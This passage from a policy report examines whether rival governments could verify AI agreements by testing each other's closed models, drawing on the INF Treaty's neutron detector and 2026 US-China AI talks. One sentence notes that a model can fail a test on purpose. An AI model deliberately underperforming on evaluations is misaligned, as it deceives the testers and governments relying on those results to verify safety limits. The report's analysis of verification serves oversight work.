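Access depends both on trust and on how badly a country needs to check. On trust alone, China would presumably do worse than Britain, a close ally whose testers still had to wait at the White House's request to companies. But countries send weapons inspectors mostly to places they distrust, and a government that isn't worried about an ally's models has little reason to demand their weights.

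Fear can also change what governments will accept. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as signs that a grave threat can lead countries to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly, even the United States and the Soviet Union. It adds that countries might cooperate only if they can check each other's compliance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that governments that believe more strongly in large-scale AI risk would care less about sovereignty, precedent and how easily they could verify an agreement.

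If that's right, access between rivals could stay close to zero for years and then expand quickly after a serious accident, rather than grow step by step from what allies already get. The testing methods would have to exist by then, but as far as is known, nobody has tried most of them on a closed model, even with a friendly government.

The best-known precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. It allowed each country to station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that the treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. The missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so experts built a detector that told them apart by measuring neutrons,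 with little disruption to the missile forces.

Inspectors used the detector only to tell which of two missiles they were looking at, and they could do that without launching the missile or taking it apart. An AI test measures how much a model can do, usually by having the model do it, so testers come away with examples of the ability they were worried about. The result also depends on the testers' skill, and a model, unlike a missile, can fail on purpose.

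*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* concludes that AI has no comparable way to detect harm in advance. Methods for reading a model's internals might one day provide one, but they don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how a powerful country might reassure others about its AI, also treats verifying claims about AI systems as an unsolved technical problem.

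Such a method may still be possible. Experts built the neutron detector because the treaty needed it, and few people have had a comparable reason to build an equivalent for AI. A useful version might run an agreed test inside sealed equipment and report only whether the score was above or below the limit, so that neither the model nor the test questions had to be revealed to the other side. Both sides would still have to trust the equipment and agree on what went into the test, and they would need some proof that the model inside was the real one.

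Negotiators can also choose a limit that is easy to measure, such as one on computing power, which inspectors could check by counting chips without examining a model. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer chips.

### What the United States and China have discussed

Official contact on AI increased in 2026, but the US and Chinese governments don't appear to have discussed testing each other's closed models. They planned AI talks after the summit between Trump and Xi in May, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported in September that the talks would continue and described a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

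Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". Both set the next exchange for November, and neither quoted passage mentions testing.

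On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would involve sharing testing methods but not the models themselves. Even this could be difficult, because governments keep the most useful methods secret.

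Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent's account afterwards covered military decisions. He also argued that American companies had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. No public report seems to confirm that the exchange planned for November took place.

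Some commentators in China's media want the talks to go further. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, suggested starting with definitions in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, arguing that the two countries can't coordinate if they disagree about what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The dispute over the 50% limit shows why definitions matter, since much of it was about what the limit applied to.

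*中美AI合作有何新空间* (Zhang, 2026), a commentary from the business news outlet Yicai, considers cooperation on safety tests and technical standards fairly feasible. Zhang would start with less sensitive subjects, such as watermarks, privacy and labels for AI-generated content, and make some test methods compatible, but would keep strict limits on military AI and on the ability to attack critical infrastructure. Those are among the abilities that a red line would most need to cover, so this approach would build working relations without testing the most dangerous abilities.

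The two governments could test the same open-weight model separately and compare their results, which would bring them closer to the hard problem without sharing any secrets. They would need this practice because, under a red line agreed between rivals, one government might take a discrepancy for evidence of cheating, even if it was like Japan's faulty first score for GLM-5.3, which Japan and the United States could treat as a technical problem.
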